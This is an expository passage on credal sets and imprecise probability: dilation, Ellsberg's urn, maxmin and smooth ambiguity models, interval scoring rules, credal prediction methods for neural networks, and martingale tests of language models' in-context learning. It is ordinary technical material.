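Walley's main argument for the model is that inferences shouldn't depend on how someone lists the possible outcomes. Suppose 7 of 10 marbles drawn from a bag are red. If the forecaster distinguishes only red from not red, the uniform prior gives red a probability of 8/12, or 0.67, on the next draw. If the forecaster lists 12 colors, the uniform prior gives 8/22, or 0.36. Walley's model gives the interval from 7/12 to 9/12 in both cases. No single uniform prior avoids this problem, which is most serious when nobody knows which colors the bag contains.

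However, the model still needs a value for s. CRAN's *Package 'imprecise101'*, the manual for an add-on to the statistics language R, gives 2 as the default. With s = 20, the interval after 7 heads in 10 flips would run from 0.23 to 0.90. Someone has to choose how fast the set narrows as data come in, much as someone has to choose the weights in a mixture.

### When information widens the interval

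Updating a credal set member by member can also make its forecasts less precise. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and a coin from the bag of 0.2 and 0.8 coins, then announces only whether the two results match. Before the announcement, every member gives the fair coin a 0.5 probability of heads. Let p be a member's probability of heads for the coin from the bag. By Bayes' rule, that member's probability that the fair coin landed heads becomes p after "match" and 1 − p after "no match". Since p ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 across the set, either announcement widens the set's forecast for the fair coin from exactly 0.5 to the interval from 0.2 to 0.8.

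Statisticians call this dilation. An observation dilates the interval for an event if every possible result leads to an interval that contains the original one. Wasserman and Seidenfeld review the effect in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994), a year after they characterized the sets prone to it. They point out that it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* collects passages that contrast dilation with the more usual shrinking of sets as shared evidence grows.

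A bet shows the conflict. A ticket costs $45 and pays $100 if the fair coin landed heads. Before the announcement, the ticket is worth $50 under every prior in the set, so a forecaster who judges bets by their worst case buys it and expects to gain $5. After either announcement, its worst-case value is $20, so the forecaster turns it down. A forecaster who foresees this should be willing to pay up to $5 not to hear the announcement.

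This can't happen under a single prior. With p = 0.62, for instance, "match" raises the ticket's value to $62 and "no match" lowers it to $38. The forecaster buys only after "match" and expects to gain $8.50 on average, more than the $5 expected without the information.

Defenders of credal sets have a good explanation for why the belief about the fair coin becomes imprecise. After "match", heads on the fair coin and heads on the other coin are the same event, so anyone who refuses to give the other coin a precise probability can't give one to the fair coin. But this doesn't solve the problem with the bet, where the forecaster would still pay to avoid free information.

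### Ellsberg's urn

So far, learning has been easier with a mixture prior than with a credal set, and the mixture can express nearly everything the set can. The best evidence for credal sets comes from people's choices. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes situations in which many reasonable people make choices that no assignment of probabilities can explain.

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and a person chooses first between these two bets:

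- $100 if the ball is red
- $100 if the ball is black

The same person then chooses between two more bets on the same draw:

- $100 if the ball is red or yellow
- $100 if the ball is black or yellow

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow".

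Let r, b and y be the probabilities of red, black and yellow for someone who maximizes expected utility and prefers more money to less. Preferring red to black implies r > b. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow implies b + y > r + y, so b > r. No probabilities satisfy both conditions. The contradiction doesn't depend on how much the person values $100, so risk aversion can't explain the choices.

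A mixture over possible urns doesn't help. A forecaster could put weights on all 61 possible numbers of black balls, but the expected utility of each bet depends only on the average number. The spread of these weights affects joint forecasts of several draws but not a bet on one draw. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) makes a related point about a biased prior. A person might avoid an uncertain bet because of a pessimistic guess about the urn's contents. If the prizes for the two colors are then swapped, the same guess should make the uncertain bet attractive, yet people keep avoiding it.

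One could call these people irrational, and some of them might change their minds after seeing the algebra. But Leonard Savage, who wrote the axioms that these choices violate, made the same choices when he faced the problem.

### Choosing by the worst case

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, explain the choices with a set of priors C. A person gives an act f the value

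J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where u is the utility of a prize and E_P is the average under the prior P. The person then chooses the act with the highest value, a rule that economists call maxmin expected utility. If C allows any share of black balls, the probability of black runs from 0 to 2/3. The worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for red but 0 for black. It is 2/3 for black or yellow but only 1/3 for red or yellow, since there may be no yellow balls. The rule therefore gives the common pattern.

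The representation follows from axioms about preferences. Most of them are standard, such as the requirement that preferences rank all acts consistently. The two distinctive ones concern mixing bets by chance. Uncertainty aversion requires that if a person likes two acts equally, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, someone who is indifferent between $100 on black and $100 on yellow may prefer to let a fair coin decide between them. The coin gives a winning chance of exactly 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so it works as a hedge. Certainty independence requires that mixing two acts with the same sure prize never reverses the preference between them, because a sure prize can't hedge anything. (Expected utility requires this for mixtures with any third act.)

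Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that, except for people who are indifferent between everything, the preferences determine exactly one closed, convex set C. Choices can therefore reveal a set of priors, just as they can reveal a single prior for someone who maximizes expected utility. But the recovered set combines what a person knows with how cautious the person is. Someone who thinks the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, but isn't very cautious, might make the same choices as a more cautious person who thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.47.

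Ellsberg had suggested a less extreme rule, which averages the worst case with a single best estimate. If the best estimate is one third for each color and the two are weighted equally, a bet on black is worth $17 and a bet on red $33, while a bet on red or yellow is worth $50 and a bet on black or yellow $67. As Ellsberg put it, people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate, without expecting the worst.

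### Ambiguity aversion from one weighted mixture

The same choices can come from a single weighted mixture, if the person doesn't simply average over it. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give an act f the value

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])]

Here π is one possible set of probabilities for the outcomes, such as those for an urn with 60 black balls, and μ assigns weights to the possible πs. The inner average is the act's expected utility if π is true. The function φ transforms this number before the outer average combines the results. If φ is a straight line, the two averages reduce to one and the rule is expected utility under an ordinary mixture. If φ is concave, meaning it rises more and more slowly, a bet loses value when its chance of winning differs between the πs.

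Suppose an urn with 60 black balls and an urn with 60 yellow balls have equal weights, and φ is the square root. Winning $100 has utility 1 and winning nothing has utility 0.

| $100 if the ball is | Average chance | Lowest chance | Average square root of the chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Black | 0.33 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Red or yellow | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Black or yellow | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

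With the average chances, the two bets in each pair tie, while the other two columns both show the common pattern. The smooth model can also describe people who prefer the ambiguous bets, by using a convex φ. With φ(x) = x², for example, black is worth 0.22 and red 0.11. The weights μ can stay the same when φ changes, so the model separates beliefs about the urn from attitudes to not knowing its contents.

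Klibanoff and colleagues note that maxmin is a limiting case of the smooth model, reached as aversion to ambiguity becomes infinite. With φ(x) = −exp(−αx) and equal weights on the two urns as before, the bet on red or yellow is as good as a known 40% chance of winning when α = 10. When α = 100, it is as good as a 34% chance, close to the worst case of one third. Even if the urn with 60 black balls had a weight of only 0.1, the figure for α = 100 would be 36%. In the limit, the size of the weights doesn't matter, provided they aren't zero, and the mixture can stand in for a credal set.

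The smooth model separates uncertainty about the true probabilities from uncertainty about the outcome given those probabilities, and a forecast for a single draw doesn't supply that separation. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) derives the smooth model from axioms and studies the case in which the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. In repeated coin flips, for example, the long-run share of heads reveals the bias. By de Finetti's theorem, the joint forecasts for the flips then determine the weights on the possible biases. A network whose forecasts fit one prior over biases therefore supplies μ, and its user only has to add φ. An event that happens once, such as a particular election, has no comparable way to separate the two levels of uncertainty.

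Larry Epstein argued in 2010 that Ellsberg-style thought experiments pose problems for the smooth ambiguity model. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply from the model's proponents, argues that these experiments contain no paradox and show some of the model's advantages over maxmin.

### The least favorable prior

Defenders of single priors have another argument, which applies to maxmin itself. Suppose a person has finitely many options and may choose among them at random, and the set of priors is closed and convex. For finitely many outcomes, the minimax theorem of game theory then gives

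max over d of min over P of E_P[u(d)] = min over P of max over d of E_P[u(d)]

where d is an option, possibly randomized. A prior P that attains the minimum on the right is called least favorable, because even the best response to it does poorly. The worst-case choice is also an optimal choice for an ordinary expected-utility maximizer with that prior, though other choices may tie with it.

A similar result covers forecasts scored by log loss. For one flip of a coin with bias 0.2 or 0.8, a forecast of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.693 nats under either bias. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.835 nats if the bias is 0.2. The forecast with the lowest worst-case loss is therefore 0.5, and the least favorable prior is the equal mixture.

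The argument becomes stronger over a sequence of flips. A forecaster who updates every mixture in the set and considers only the next flip each time will forecast 0.5 forever. A forecaster who minimizes worst-case total loss over the whole sequence should forecast exactly as the equal mixture does, which gives 0.79 after three heads. By symmetry, this plan does equally well on both coins, and no other plan has a lower loss on its worse coin. Minimizing worst-case total loss therefore leads to a weighted mixture, and the weights allow the forecaster to learn from the flips.

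Whether a single prior can reproduce a worst-case choice can depend on whether the person can randomize. Suppose a person can choose one of three free gifts: $40, a ticket that pays $100 on heads, or a ticket that pays $100 on tails. If the probability of heads can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, each ticket has a worst-case value of $20, so a person who maximizes worst-case value and can't randomize takes the $40. No single prior would lead someone who maximizes expected money to do the same, because under any prior at least one ticket is worth $50 or more. If the person can choose a ticket by tossing a separate fair coin, the worst-case value rises to $50, and the $40 is no longer the best choice.

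Even where the theorem holds, the least favorable prior depends on the decision. Suppose a ticket that pays $100 on heads costs $45. The worst-case chooser turns it down, as would someone with a single prior that gives heads a probability of at most 0.45. The worst-case chooser also turns down the same ticket on tails, but a single prior would justify that only if it gave tails a probability of at most 0.45. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so no single prior justifies both refusals.

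In Ellsberg's urn, by contrast, one prior makes both common choices optimal, because giving black a probability of 1/3 makes each pair of bets a tie. But people don't regard the bets as ties. If the prize for the bets they reject rose to $101, a forecaster with that prior would switch to those bets, but the worst-case chooser would keep the original choices.

The coin tickets also show a drawback of choosing by the worst case. Together they cost $90 and pay $100 for certain. Someone who chooses this way refuses both tickets when considering each separately, and so misses a sure gain of $10, but would buy them as a package. Someone who uses the equal mixture buys each ticket even when considering it separately. Missing a sure gain is a milder fault than the sure loss of the incoherent bookmaker in the earlier example, but it shows that the worst-case chooser's decisions depend on how the offers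 are grouped.

### Whether the weights claim too much

The main objection to mixtures is that the weights express knowledge that nobody has. Löhr and colleagues describe the argument that sets represent ignorance better, because a distribution always assumes more than which models are plausible and which aren't. Grau-Moya and colleagues say that it doesn't seem sensible to act confidently on a made-up prior. They also report the opposite view, that an agent who can't assign a prior is irrational.

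The objection matters most when data are scarce. After three heads, a forecaster who started with a weight of 0.5 on the 0.8 coin forecasts 0.79, while one who started with 0.01 forecasts 0.44. Someone who knows nothing about the bag can't justify choosing one forecast over the other. But after 7 heads in 10 flips, every starting weight between 0.1 and 0.9 leads to a forecast between 0.78 and 0.80. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the same process for a set of priors, whose members become more similar as evidence accumulates, until taking the minimum has no effect. This happens with Walley's set but not with the set of all mixtures, which includes priors that evidence never changes.

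The user of a credal set also has to assume things that nobody may know, such as that a bias of 0.2 is possible and 0.1 is not, or that s is 2 and not 20. A full list of weights requires more such assumptions, so the objection is fair, but the difference is one of degree.

### What a mixture can replace

A mixture can replace a credal set for describing how uncertain a forecaster is about the task and for learning from data, provided its weights aren't zero or extremely small. It can also replace the set in a single decision specified in advance, if the minimax conditions hold and the weights are those of the least favorable prior. For cautious choices across many decisions, the mixture needs a rule that treats its components separately, as the smooth model's does. Such a rule requires the joint forecasts or the weights themselves, not just the next-flip forecast, and it's unclear whether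 networks expose those weights internally.

A mixture prior assigns a definite probability to every event, so it can't withhold one. It also ranks every pair of bets by expected utility, though it may rank them equal. With a credal set, a person can prefer one bet to another only when it has higher expected utility under every member of the set, and otherwise leave the two unranked. For the coin from the bag, that person would have no preference between $100 on heads and a sure $45. Adding $1 to the sure amount wouldn't create a preference, but it would if the two options had been ranked exactly equal.

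Ignoring a mixture's weights recovers the set for the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, whose biases are the components, but not for Walley's set, whose members are whole priors. Averaging those priors gives one smooth distribution over all biases from 0 to 1. Ignoring its weights leaves every bias possible and every prior over them allowed, so the interval for the next flip would stay at 0 to 1 however many flips we observed. Walley's own interval after 7 heads in 10 flips is 7/12 to 9/12. De Finetti's theorem recovers the weights on the biases but not which priors were averaged, because many different sets of priors have the same average.

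## What would make a trained model hold a set

Someone who wants to choose cautiously across many decisions may need a credal set, so it matters whether training could give a network one. Training with log loss leads to a single forecast. To get an interval instead, the trainer needs both a network that can output one and a score that rewards an honest interval.

### Scoring an interval

Suppose a forecaster's probability of heads ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and the forecaster judges each report by its worst-case expected loss. A report of 0.5 has an expected log loss of 0.693 nats whatever the coin's bias. To make the honest report, "0.2 to 0.8", strictly better, a trainer must give it a worst-case expected loss below 0.693. Because 0.5 lies within the interval, the expected loss of that report for a fair coin is then also below 0.693, so someone who knows the coin is fair does better by reporting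 "0.2 to 0.8" than by reporting 0.5. If the trainer makes the two losses equal, both forecasters are indifferent between the two reports.

*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2012) proves the general result that no real-valued score is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts, meaning that no such score always makes the honest report the uniquely best one. The paper instead offers a lexicographic score, in which a further score breaks ties. In an invented example, the two reports above both have a main loss of 0.693, and the tie-breaker gives the report of 0.5 a loss of 1 after heads and −1 after tails, and the interval a loss of 0.1 either way. For the fair-coin forecaster, reporting 0.5 has an average tie-breaking loss of 0, so it beats the interval. For the other forecaster, reporting 0.5 has a worst-case average loss of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the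 interval wins.

This remedy doesn't work for gradient descent, which minimizes a single number. Adding the tie-breaker to the main loss, however small its weight, gives a real-valued score again, so the theorem still applies.

Later papers relax other assumptions. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) gives up strictness, so an honest report need only score at least as well as the alternatives. A network trained on such a score could settle on any report that ties with the honest one. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025), the person who will use the forecast first tells the forecaster how they will resolve the imprecision, for example by averaging or by taking the worst case, and the score randomizes over such rules. The randomization matters because under one fixed rule, such as averaging, different sets with the same average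 would score the same.

Even a perfect scoring rule could only elicit a set that the forecaster already has, and nothing in meta-training on average loss would make a network form one. One method that Löhr and colleagues tested uses a network that outputs a lower and an upper probability for each class. They found that the network's output converges to nearly a point prediction, because its loss function pulls the two bounds together.

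### Putting the set into the training data

A trainer can avoid this collapse by using sets as training targets. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) does this for classifiers whose training labels come from disagreeing annotators. If 70% of annotators call a picture a cat, the target is the set of all distributions that give "cat" a probability of at least 0.7. The remaining 0.3 of probability may go to any class, including "cat".

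Their network has two output heads on a shared body. The pessimistic head minimizes its loss under the least favorable distribution in the target set, and the optimistic head under the most favorable one. The predicted set is the two outputs and all mixtures of them. With two classes, "cat" and "dog", the best pessimistic output gives "cat" 0.7 and the best optimistic output gives it 1, so the mixtures cover the target interval from 0.7 to 1. With a third class, "horse", the best pessimistic output gives "cat" 0.7 and each of the others 0.15. The mixtures then leave out most of the target set, including the distribution with 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog".

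The resulting set has whatever imprecision the trainer put into the labels. Wang and Chau's rule uses only the share of annotators, so 7 out of 10 and 700 out of 1,000 produce the same set. Walley's interval would be much narrower for the larger sample. The width of Wang and Chau's set represents disagreement among annotators, which adding more annotators may not reduce.

The same idea would work for coins. One output head could be trained only on near-fair coins and another only on coins with uniformly distributed biases. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the first would forecast a 0.57 probability of heads on the next flip and the second 0.67. If no later step averaged these forecasts, nobody would have to weight the two priors, but the trainer would still have chosen which priors to include.

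### An ensemble that disagrees about new things

In 2022, Grau-Moya and colleagues wanted agents that respond to ambiguity (unknown probabilities) as well as risk (known probabilities). Standard meta-training produces agents that are neutral toward ambiguity, because an agent earns the highest average payoff by acting on the posterior predictive distribution as if every probability were known.

Their remedy has two stages. They first train an ensemble of agents separately on the same familiar situations, each from different random weights. All the agents approach the same optimal behavior there, but they tend to disagree in new situations, where nothing in training makes them agree. The researchers then freeze the ensemble and train a second policy to choose the actions. In the urn experiments, this policy receives the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's estimated values for each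 action but doesn't see the urns directly. If it did, it could learn to recognize particular objects and ignore the disagreement.

Each urn held ten marbles. The reward was 0 for a white marble, 1 for a green one and −1 for a red one. The ensemble was trained only on these colors, while the second policy was also trained on blue marbles, whose reward was −1, 0, 1 or 2 depending on the experiment. In the test, the agent chose between an urn of ten white marbles and an urn that mixed red and green marbles with yellow ones, a color that no part of the system had been trained on.

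The researchers tested five trained systems on all 66 possible mixtures, with 100 orderings of the marbles for each. With 20 agents in the ensemble, the standard deviation of their estimates rose with the number of yellow marbles, while their mean still changed sensibly with the numbers of red and green ones. As yellow marbles were added, the second policy chose the white urn more often if blue marbles had carried a penalty in training, and the urn containing the yellow marbles more often if blue marbles had carried a high reward.

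In a harder version, the agent couldn't see what the urns contained and had to learn about them from 20 draws. It always sampled the white urn first, which makes sense because one draw reveals the value of an urn with a single color. After that, penalties for blue marbles again made the agent cautious about yellow ones, while rewards for blue marbles made it bold.

The last experiment used a small grid world with 20 marbles, in which the agent could see only two tiles in each direction. Over 200 random layouts, agents with good experiences of blue marbles picked up more of the new gray marbles than agents with bad experiences. The agents with bad experiences avoided both red and gray marbles, which left them fewer paths, so they also collected slightly fewer green ones.

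### Credal set or novelty detector

Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the ensemble as acting as a set of priors. The comparison has some merit, because the members give rival estimates without weights, and more training on a new situation would bring them together, just as data narrow many credal sets. The system also separates two cases that can look the same in a single forecast. Its members agree about an urn with five red and five green marbles, even though that urn is very risky, but disagree about an urn full of yellow marbles.

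However, the ensemble's disagreement indicates novelty, because every member learns the same prior over familiar tasks. Suppose training included many urns like Ellsberg's, with known colors in hidden proportions. Each member would learn the average payoff over those urns, and the ensemble would agree on it. The second policy would then detect no ambiguity in the case that motivates credal sets. The members disagree over yellow marbles because they have different random starting weights and extrapolate differently, not because they hold different priors that the evidence allows.

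The second policy doesn't apply a worst-case rule either. It maximizes its average payoff over familiar urns and urns with blue marbles, so it learns roughly what new marbles tend to pay. A single pessimistic prior could produce the same caution. Swapping the payoffs, as in their argument about Ellsberg's urn, would distinguish that prior from a set of priors, but none of their experiments does this.

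Novelty detection is still useful. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) distinguish uncertainty about a predicted distribution, which a credal set expresses, from the unfamiliarity of an input. They note that it isn't clear how unfamiliarity should affect a decision. Grau-Moya and colleagues' second policy offers one approach: it learns from experience how unfamiliar things usually turn out. This is reliable only to the extent that new kinds of unfamiliar things resemble the ones it learned from.

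### Keeping every plausible model

Löhr and colleagues define their set by evidence instead, applying to whole networks the relative-likelihood threshold α that earlier served to discard priors. A large network has far too many possible settings to list, so they approximate the set:

1. Train one network as well as possible and record its likelihood.
2. Start each of the other networks nearly certain of one class, using a different class for each as far as possible.
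3. Stop training each network when its likelihood reaches a chosen fraction of the best one. The fractions are spread between α and 1.
4. For a new input, report the lowest and highest probability that any of the networks gives to each class.

The unusual start matters because networks trained in the ordinary way end up close together. With this start, the set spans every possible forecast at first and shrinks as the networks learn.

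To evaluate the intervals, the researchers used data with many human labels per item, such as 100 judgments on whether one sentence implies another, and treated the label frequencies as the true probabilities. Coverage is the share of items for which the predicted set contains the true distribution, and efficiency is 1 minus the average width of the intervals. By changing α, they could trade coverage for efficiency over a wide range, including high coverage. Most competing methods gave only one fixed combination. One of those methods, by Michele Caprio and colleagues, uses a set of priors, but over network weights rather than tasks. On the sentence data, it did worse than the relative-likelihood method on coverage and efficiency together.

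### Intervals from TabPFN without retraining

Training 20 networks is practical for a small image classifier but not for a model like TabPFN. Hofman and colleagues therefore start from a single trained model and deliberately make its forecasts worse, which they call decalibration. They work with the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities:

1. Compute the likelihood that the model gives to a set of labeled examples.
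2. Pick a class and add the same number t to its logit in every example.
3. Find the lowest and highest t that keep the likelihood at or above α times its original value.
4. For a new input, apply each of these two shifts to get the ends of the interval for that class.
5. Repeat for the other classes.

If the model's original probability for the class is p, the shifted probability is

p(t) = p eᵗ / (1 − p + p eᵗ)

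Suppose a model gives class A a probability of 0.7 for each of ten examples, and seven of them belong to class A. With α = 0.8, the allowed shifts run from about −0.45 to 0.48, and the interval is 0.60 to 0.79. With 100 examples, 70 of them in class A, the interval narrows to 0.67 to 0.73.

Shifting all the logits independently would give wider intervals. Hofman and colleagues show that the upper end of such an interval is easy to compute but the lower end generally isn't, so they shift one class at a time. This requires two small optimizations per class and no access to the model's weights. For TabPFN, whose training data are unavailable, they compute the likelihood on labeled data from the current table.

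The coverage test requires true probabilities, which real tables don't provide. Hofman and colleagues therefore fitted a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to each table and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels from those probabilities, gave the relabeled data to TabPFN and checked whether the resulting intervals contained the forest's probabilities on held-out rows. They report that, on the multi-class tables of the TabArena benchmark, the intervals were small and often contained those probabilities. They had no other method to compare with because the rest require training an ensemble. The test also relies on real probabilities resembling those of a forest of shallow trees.

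Decalibration also has a more basic limit. In the formula for p(t), once the shifts are fixed, the interval depends only on the model's original forecast. In the ten-example case, any new row with a forecast of 0.5 gets the interval 0.39 to 0.62, whether the model has seen hundreds of similar rows or none. Decalibration therefore can't distinguish a coin known to be fair from an unknown coin in the same table, the distinction that motivated credal sets. It does reflect how much labeled data there is overall.

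This also weakens a result from Hofman and colleagues, in which TabPFN's accuracy improved faster when it was given labels for the rows with the most uncertain intervals than when it was given labels for random rows. The intervals add no information to the forecasts, so a rule based on the forecasts alone could have chosen the same rows.

A comparison on images shows the cost of using a single model. The networks had learned to recognize ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and the test mixed such pictures with photographs of house numbers. The uncertainty score was the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the predicted set. The table gives the chance that a house number received a higher score than a familiar picture, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

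| α | Relative likelihood, 20 networks | Decalibration, one network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.948 | 0.894 |
| 0.95 | 0.917 | 0.885 |
| 0.8 | 0.906 | 0.744 |
| 0.6 | 0.862 | 0.415 |
| 0.4 | 0.739 | 0.303 |
| 0.2 | 0.582 | 0.474 |

Both methods detect unfamiliar inputs best at α = 1, where the definition admits only models that fit as well as the best one. The 20 networks still differ at this value because they reach similar likelihoods in different ways, so their spread is much like that of Grau-Moya and colleagues' ensemble. A lower α tends to be better for covering the true probabilities. No single value is best for both, which suggests that detection and coverage are different tasks.

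The decalibrated forecasts also do not come from a set of priors. If we take a network that follows Laplace's rule exactly and double its odds of heads at every step, it forecasts heads with probability 0.67 at first, 0.80 after a head and 0.50 after a tail. "Heads, then tails" then has probability 0.13 and "tails, then heads" 0.17. Any prior over biases would give the two orders the same probability, so none fits the shifted forecasts, although one fits the originals.

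### Priors chosen at test time

A network can also take the prior as part of its input at run time. *Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (Chang, Loka and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer that does this.

For coins, a trainer could start each sequence with two numbers, a and b, saying that the prior counts as a heads and b tails. The program samples a and b, then a bias from that prior, then the flips. By the same derivation as before, the best forecast after k heads in n flips is

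(k + a)/(n + a + b)

The prompt (1, 1) therefore calls for Laplace's rule, and (10, 10) for the forecasts suited to near-fair coins.

A single larger prior over a, b and the bias can describe all of this. The prompt conditions that prior on particular values of a and b. Because the prompt always gives the pair, the best forecast doesn't depend on how often the trainer sampled it, as long as training covers it. In this sense the network has a family of priors but does not weight them.

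The weights affect the forecast again when the prompt omits the index. If training sometimes hides a and b, the best forecast in those cases is an average over the possible pairs, weighted by how often each occurred in training. Training that never hides them doesn't determine what the network forecasts when they are missing.

A prompt can also indicate the prior through examples. Suppose half the bags in training contain near-fair coins, drawn from the (10, 10) prior, and half contain coins with uniformly distributed biases. The prompt shows two other coins from the same bag, each with nine heads in ten flips. Those results favor the uniform bag by about 14 to 1. For a new coin with 7 heads in 10 flips, they raise the forecast from 0.61 to 0.66. The network is updating a single prior over bags here, not selecting a prior from an unweighted set.

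A network may also be able to use any prior in a family without holding that family as a belief. The formula (k + a)/(n + a + b) covers every choice of a and b, but that doesn't make the formula uncertain between them. To get a credal forecast, someone has to decide which pairs are admissible, run the network on them and keep the lowest and highest forecasts, so the set belongs to the network and this procedure together. For Walley's model with s = 2, the admissible pairs are those with a + b = 2. After 7 heads in 10 flips, running the network with a close to 0 and then close to 2 gives forecasts close to 7/12 and 9/12, the ends of the model's interval.

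A trainer could build that procedure into the network by computing Walley's bounds and using them as training targets. The impossibility theorem wouldn't prevent this, because the loss would compare the outputs with the computed bounds and not with the next flip. The network would output both ends of the interval without needing an index. Its forecasts would be those of a credal set, and the interval's width would depend on the trainer's choice of s.

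## Whether language models' in-context predictions fit one prior

Nobody knows a language model's training prior, so researchers cannot compare its predictions with an exact forecast. Instead, they compare the predictions with a plausible reference or test them for properties that every prior of a certain kind would produce.

Text also isn't exchangeable, since shuffling the words of a sentence changes its probability. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Can Naturally Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, expect exchangeability only between larger units, such as separate question-answer pairs.

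A prompt is also evidence about the kind of source it comes from. Ten coin flips might come from a statistics exercise, a story about a rigged game or a list that someone typed to look random, and each would continue differently. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes the hidden variable that a model infers from its context as ranging from the style of a text to the coefficients of a regression. A language model's prior would therefore have to cover sources of text, and coin biases would be a small part of it.

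### Inferring a concept from the prompt

An influential Bayesian account of in-context learning in language models builds on this second kind of evidence. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the documents that a model is trained on. A short biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and recognizing a biography early makes the rest easier to predict. They call such a hidden property of a document its concept. Suppose a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". In their account, it does so by averaging over concepts:

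p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This is a posterior predictive distribution with concepts in place of tasks. But ordinary documents don't look like prompts. A prompt might give Einstein's nationality and then Gandhi's, whereas a biography that has just given Einstein's nationality goes on to his occupation.

Xie and colleagues consider a setting where each concept is a hidden Markov model. They prove that, with enough examples, the model's most probable answer is still the best one. They assume that the model reproduces the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurs in training. They also assume that separators such as line breaks are not much more likely under one concept than another, and that each example begins roughly the way text does after a separator. Every token and every change of hidden state must be possible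 under the prompt's concept, so that no prompt has zero probability.

The main condition is that each example must favor the right concept over any rival by more than the unnatural jumps between examples can count against it. If an example favors "biography" by 2 nats on average and the jump reduces that by at most 0.5, the odds of "biography" over a rival typically grow by a factor of at least 4.5 per example, or about 400 after four. The theorem covers only which answer the model ranks first, so a model could satisfy it whether it gave "Polish" a probability of 0.4 or 0.99.

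The researchers also trained transformers and LSTMs on a small artificial dataset of this kind. The networks learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. But larger networks did better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss. Two networks can therefore fit the training distribution equally well and still respond differently to prompts. This is less surprising given that training barely constrains predictions on rare sequences.

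The networks' answers also depended on the order of the examples, which isn't necessarily a fault. Under such a prior, an exact Bayesian's forecast could also change with the order, because the training distribution makes the examples in a prompt dependent on one another.

### The martingale tests of 2024

Falck and colleagues motivate their tests with the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. The company uses a language model to generate the other 50 results to help decide whether to stop the trial early. The order of the patients carries no information, so the average forecast for a patient shouldn't depend on whether the model generates that patient's result first or last.

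The researchers tested Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. All are now several generations old. The researchers put synthetic data in the prompt, sampled many continuations and ran two checks that follow from the martingale property. The first compares the average of the first generated observation with the averages of later ones. The second tests whether a generated head raises the probability of heads by the same amount on the next flip and on a much later flip.

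| Data in the prompt | Generated observations | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 coin flips with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 25 | Most models passed, but GPT-4 failed for two biases |
| The same | 100 | Failures were more frequent |
| 100 numbers from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1 | 50 | All models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| 80 patients, each with or without a symptom and a disease | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models shown, both failed |

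A model failed if its statistics fell outside the range a reference Bayesian would produce. For the coin, the reference Bayesian had a uniform prior. With 50 flips in the prompt, the choice of prior hardly matters, and a prior equivalent to one head and eleven tails gave almost the same range. A clear failure is therefore evidence against any ordinary prior over coin biases, not only the uniform one.

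A third check measured how widely the share of heads varied between continuations, which reflects the remaining uncertainty about the bias. When continuations are half as long as the prompt, quadrupling the number of flips in the prompt should roughly halve this spread for a Bayesian learner. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few flips. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

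Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in language models isn't Bayesian.

### Whether the source might change

The main reply is that the tests assume the source of the data stays the same, whereas a good forecaster of text should give some probability to a change, because lists end and topics change. Suppose a forecaster has seen 7 heads in 10 flips and is sure that nobody has swapped the coin so far. Before each later flip, there is a 1% chance that someone permanently replaces it with a fair coin. The forecast probability of heads is 0.665 for the next flip, 0.63 for the 25th flip from now and 0.56 for the 100th.

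This forecaster follows Bayes' rule exactly, with a prior that includes swaps, and still fails the first check. The drift is also about three times as large over 100 flips as over 25, much as in the coin experiment.

Falck and colleagues anticipated part of this. They considered a model that updates its estimate of what kind of text it is producing and has a small chance at each step of leaving the task or approximating badly. If that chance is 1%, at least one such departure occurs in 22% of continuations of length 25 and in 63% of those of length 100. They therefore emphasized short continuations and made their checks robust to outliers.

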